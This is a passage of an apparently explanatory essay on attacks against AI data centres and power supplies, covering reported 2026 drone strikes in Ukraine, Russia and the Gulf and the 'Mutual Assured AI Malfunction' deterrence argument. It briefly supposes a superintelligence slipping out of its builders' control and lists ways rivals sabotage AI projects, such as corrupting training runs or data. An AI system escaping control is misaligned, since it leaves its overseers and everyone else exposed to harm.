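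One drone may not disable a power plant, so the true numbers are probably higher. But the cost of drones alone would not protect small sites. Ukraine's FP-1 attack drone reportedly costs about $55,000, so 17 of them cost less than $1 million, while a ten-megawatt AI data centre costs about $240 million to build and equip at the prices in the earlier example. A small site's best protection is that the attacker may not know where it is.

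Ukraine has tried to spread out its generation for this reason. In June 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky told a conference in Berlin that Russian strikes had destroyed 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, equal to half of the previous winter's peak demand. He planned to add up to 1 gigawatt of gas-fired capacity that year and another 4 gigawatts in the following years, much of it in small plants. In September 2025 the energy company DTEK opened 200 megawatts of batteries, divided among six sites so that one strike could not disable them all.

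These additions have not ended the blackouts. After the November attack, parts of Kyiv and ten regions had no electricity. Small plants still send most of their power through a grid that Russia can attack, and even if Ukraine built all the plants Zelensky planned, they would replace only part of the lost capacity. They are most useful to customers that have their own plant, such as a hospital with a gas engine. A self-powered data centre can also keep running when the grid fails, as long as its fuel keeps arriving.

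### Data centres hit in the Gulf

Iran attacked American data centres in the Gulf on the second day of its war with the United States and Israel, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, confirmed on 3 March 2026 that drones had directly struck two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. The strikes caused structural damage, disrupted power and led to water damage from firefighting, according to an AWS statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra*.

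A second AWS site in Bahrain was damaged in April, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed in July to have destroyed the hub with cruise missiles. Amazon's later statements are consistent with that claim but don't prove it, because its Bahrain sites had been having problems since the spring.

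More than six months after the first attack, AWS had restored only five services in Abu Dhabi and five in Bahrain. Over 130 services in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain remained disrupted. AWS also said it had no way left to recover data that its Bahraini customers had not moved in time.

These were ordinary cloud data centres, smaller and cheaper than the largest AI campuses. The Emirates plans a five-gigawatt AI campus, and its officials have discussed building data centres underground and placing drone defences beside them. Spreading the campus across the country would make it harder to destroy. EnterpriseAM cites a Reuters report that officials may also do this, though they had not made a final decision by late October.

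Iran has also threatened the suppliers. In October the speaker of its parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned governments and companies in the region not to give finance, land or energy to AI companies that he accused of aiding attacks on Iran. A Gulf data centre with its own gas plant would still depend on a gas supplier that Iran could threaten.

### Data centres hit in Russia and Ukraine

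Russia attacked Ukrainian data centres in September 2026, and Ukraine retaliated in October. Its drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet search company, between the 8th and the 11th. The first, at Sasovo, housed two of the three supercomputers Yandex uses to develop its AI model, according to *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026). The last, at Vladimir, housed another Yandex supercomputer, Galushkin, according to Infobae's *Ucrania golpeó tres centros de datos de Yandex y desató apagones digitales* (2026). Ukraine may therefore have reached all three supercomputers within four days.

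Yandex had spread its computing over several regions, but attacks still closed two of its six data centres in Russia completely and damaged a third, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*. By 23 October, drones had also hit sites belonging to the bank Sber and the social network VKontakte, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026). Yandex's computing was still concentrated in six large sites at known addresses, which left attackers with few targets to hit. Yandex has since removed the locations of its data centres in four regions from its own maps.

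The Vladimir attack also damaged electrical substations in the city. By Sunday morning, hours after the strike, repair crews had restored about 80 per cent of the electricity in the affected areas, according to The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*. The data centre remained shut. A source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Yandex might need up to six months to replace its damaged equipment, and experts cited by Euronews thought restoring the infrastructure could take months or years.

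An attacker who wants a long interruption is therefore better off hitting the computers than the local grid. Russia may have particular trouble replacing damaged computers. Its AI companies were already struggling to obtain chips and electricity before Ukraine's data center strikes, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

Ukraine has protected some of its data by keeping it abroad. Infobae reports that AWS hosts more than 15 petabytes of data for over 60 Ukrainian organisations. That puts the data out of reach of most Russian strikes but lets an American company, and potentially the US government, interrupt access.

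### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists think the threat of such attacks could stop countries from racing to build dangerous AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI.

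The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A country that built it might dominate all the others if it kept control of the AI, and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. Rival governments would therefore have a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeded. Each government would expect this and hold back.

The authors describe a ladder of increasingly serious measures:

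1. Spies learn what the rival is building.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil its training runs.
3. Open cyberattacks disable its data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy those data centres or power plants.
5. The conflict widens to attacks on many data centres, or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

They expect that governments will rarely need to attack physically. They also doubt that a country could protect itself by moving its data centres underground. This could take three to five times as long as normal construction and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could still sabotage the site during construction, bribe its staff or hack its computers.

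Drones closed several data centres in the strikes of 2026, which supports the view that they are easy to damage. The strikes give less support to the idea that this vulnerability deters attacks, because Russia attacked Ukrainian data centres although its own were vulnerable, and Ukraine responded in kind. However, the two countries were already at war, so the risk of starting one could do little to restrain them, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues are mainly concerned with rivals that want to avoid war.

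### Whether dispersed power would weaken the threat

A large off-grid campus would probably make the threat of attack more credible. At GW Ranch in Texas, for example, an attacker could hit the data centres or the gas pipeline instead of disabling the turbines one by one. The site doesn't supply power to nearby homes, so an attack would harm fewer civilians than a strike on a shared substation. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building AI data centres in remote places for much the same reason. An attack on American soil would still be an act of war against a nuclear-armed state.

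On-site turbines could also take much longer to replace than a damaged power line. If a gigawatt campus lost its gas plant and waited a year for another, leaving its chips and buildings idle would cost about $5.1 billion. A campus that also kept a grid connection would be better protected.

Solar panels are harder to destroy because they cover so much land. But an attacker could instead hit the much smaller building that holds the computers, where one hit could do more damage than dozens on the panels.

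Dispersed power would weaken the threat of sabotage only if it helped a country spread its computing over many sites that its rivals could not find. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that mutual threats are stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and has the means to sabotage it. A training run spread over small sites would be harder to see and to sabotage. A rival could still try to corrupt the model's software or training data, which does not require finding every site.

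Off-grid power might also remove some of the milder options. A power plant with no connection to the grid or the internet is harder to hit with a cyberattack, although spies could bribe its staff or tamper with its spare parts. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend only on the threat of missiles. Governments would then have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war, which could make a crisis more dangerous.

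Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce that danger by having governments agree on the steps of the ladder in advance, open their data centres to inspection and refrain from fortifying them. They compare the ban on fortification to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Dispersal would be harder to limit by treaty than underground construction, because a company may have commercial reasons for building many small sites. The Emirates is considering dispersal to protect its investment from Iranian drones, and a rival could not easily tell that motive from a plan to make a dangerous AI project harder to sabotage.
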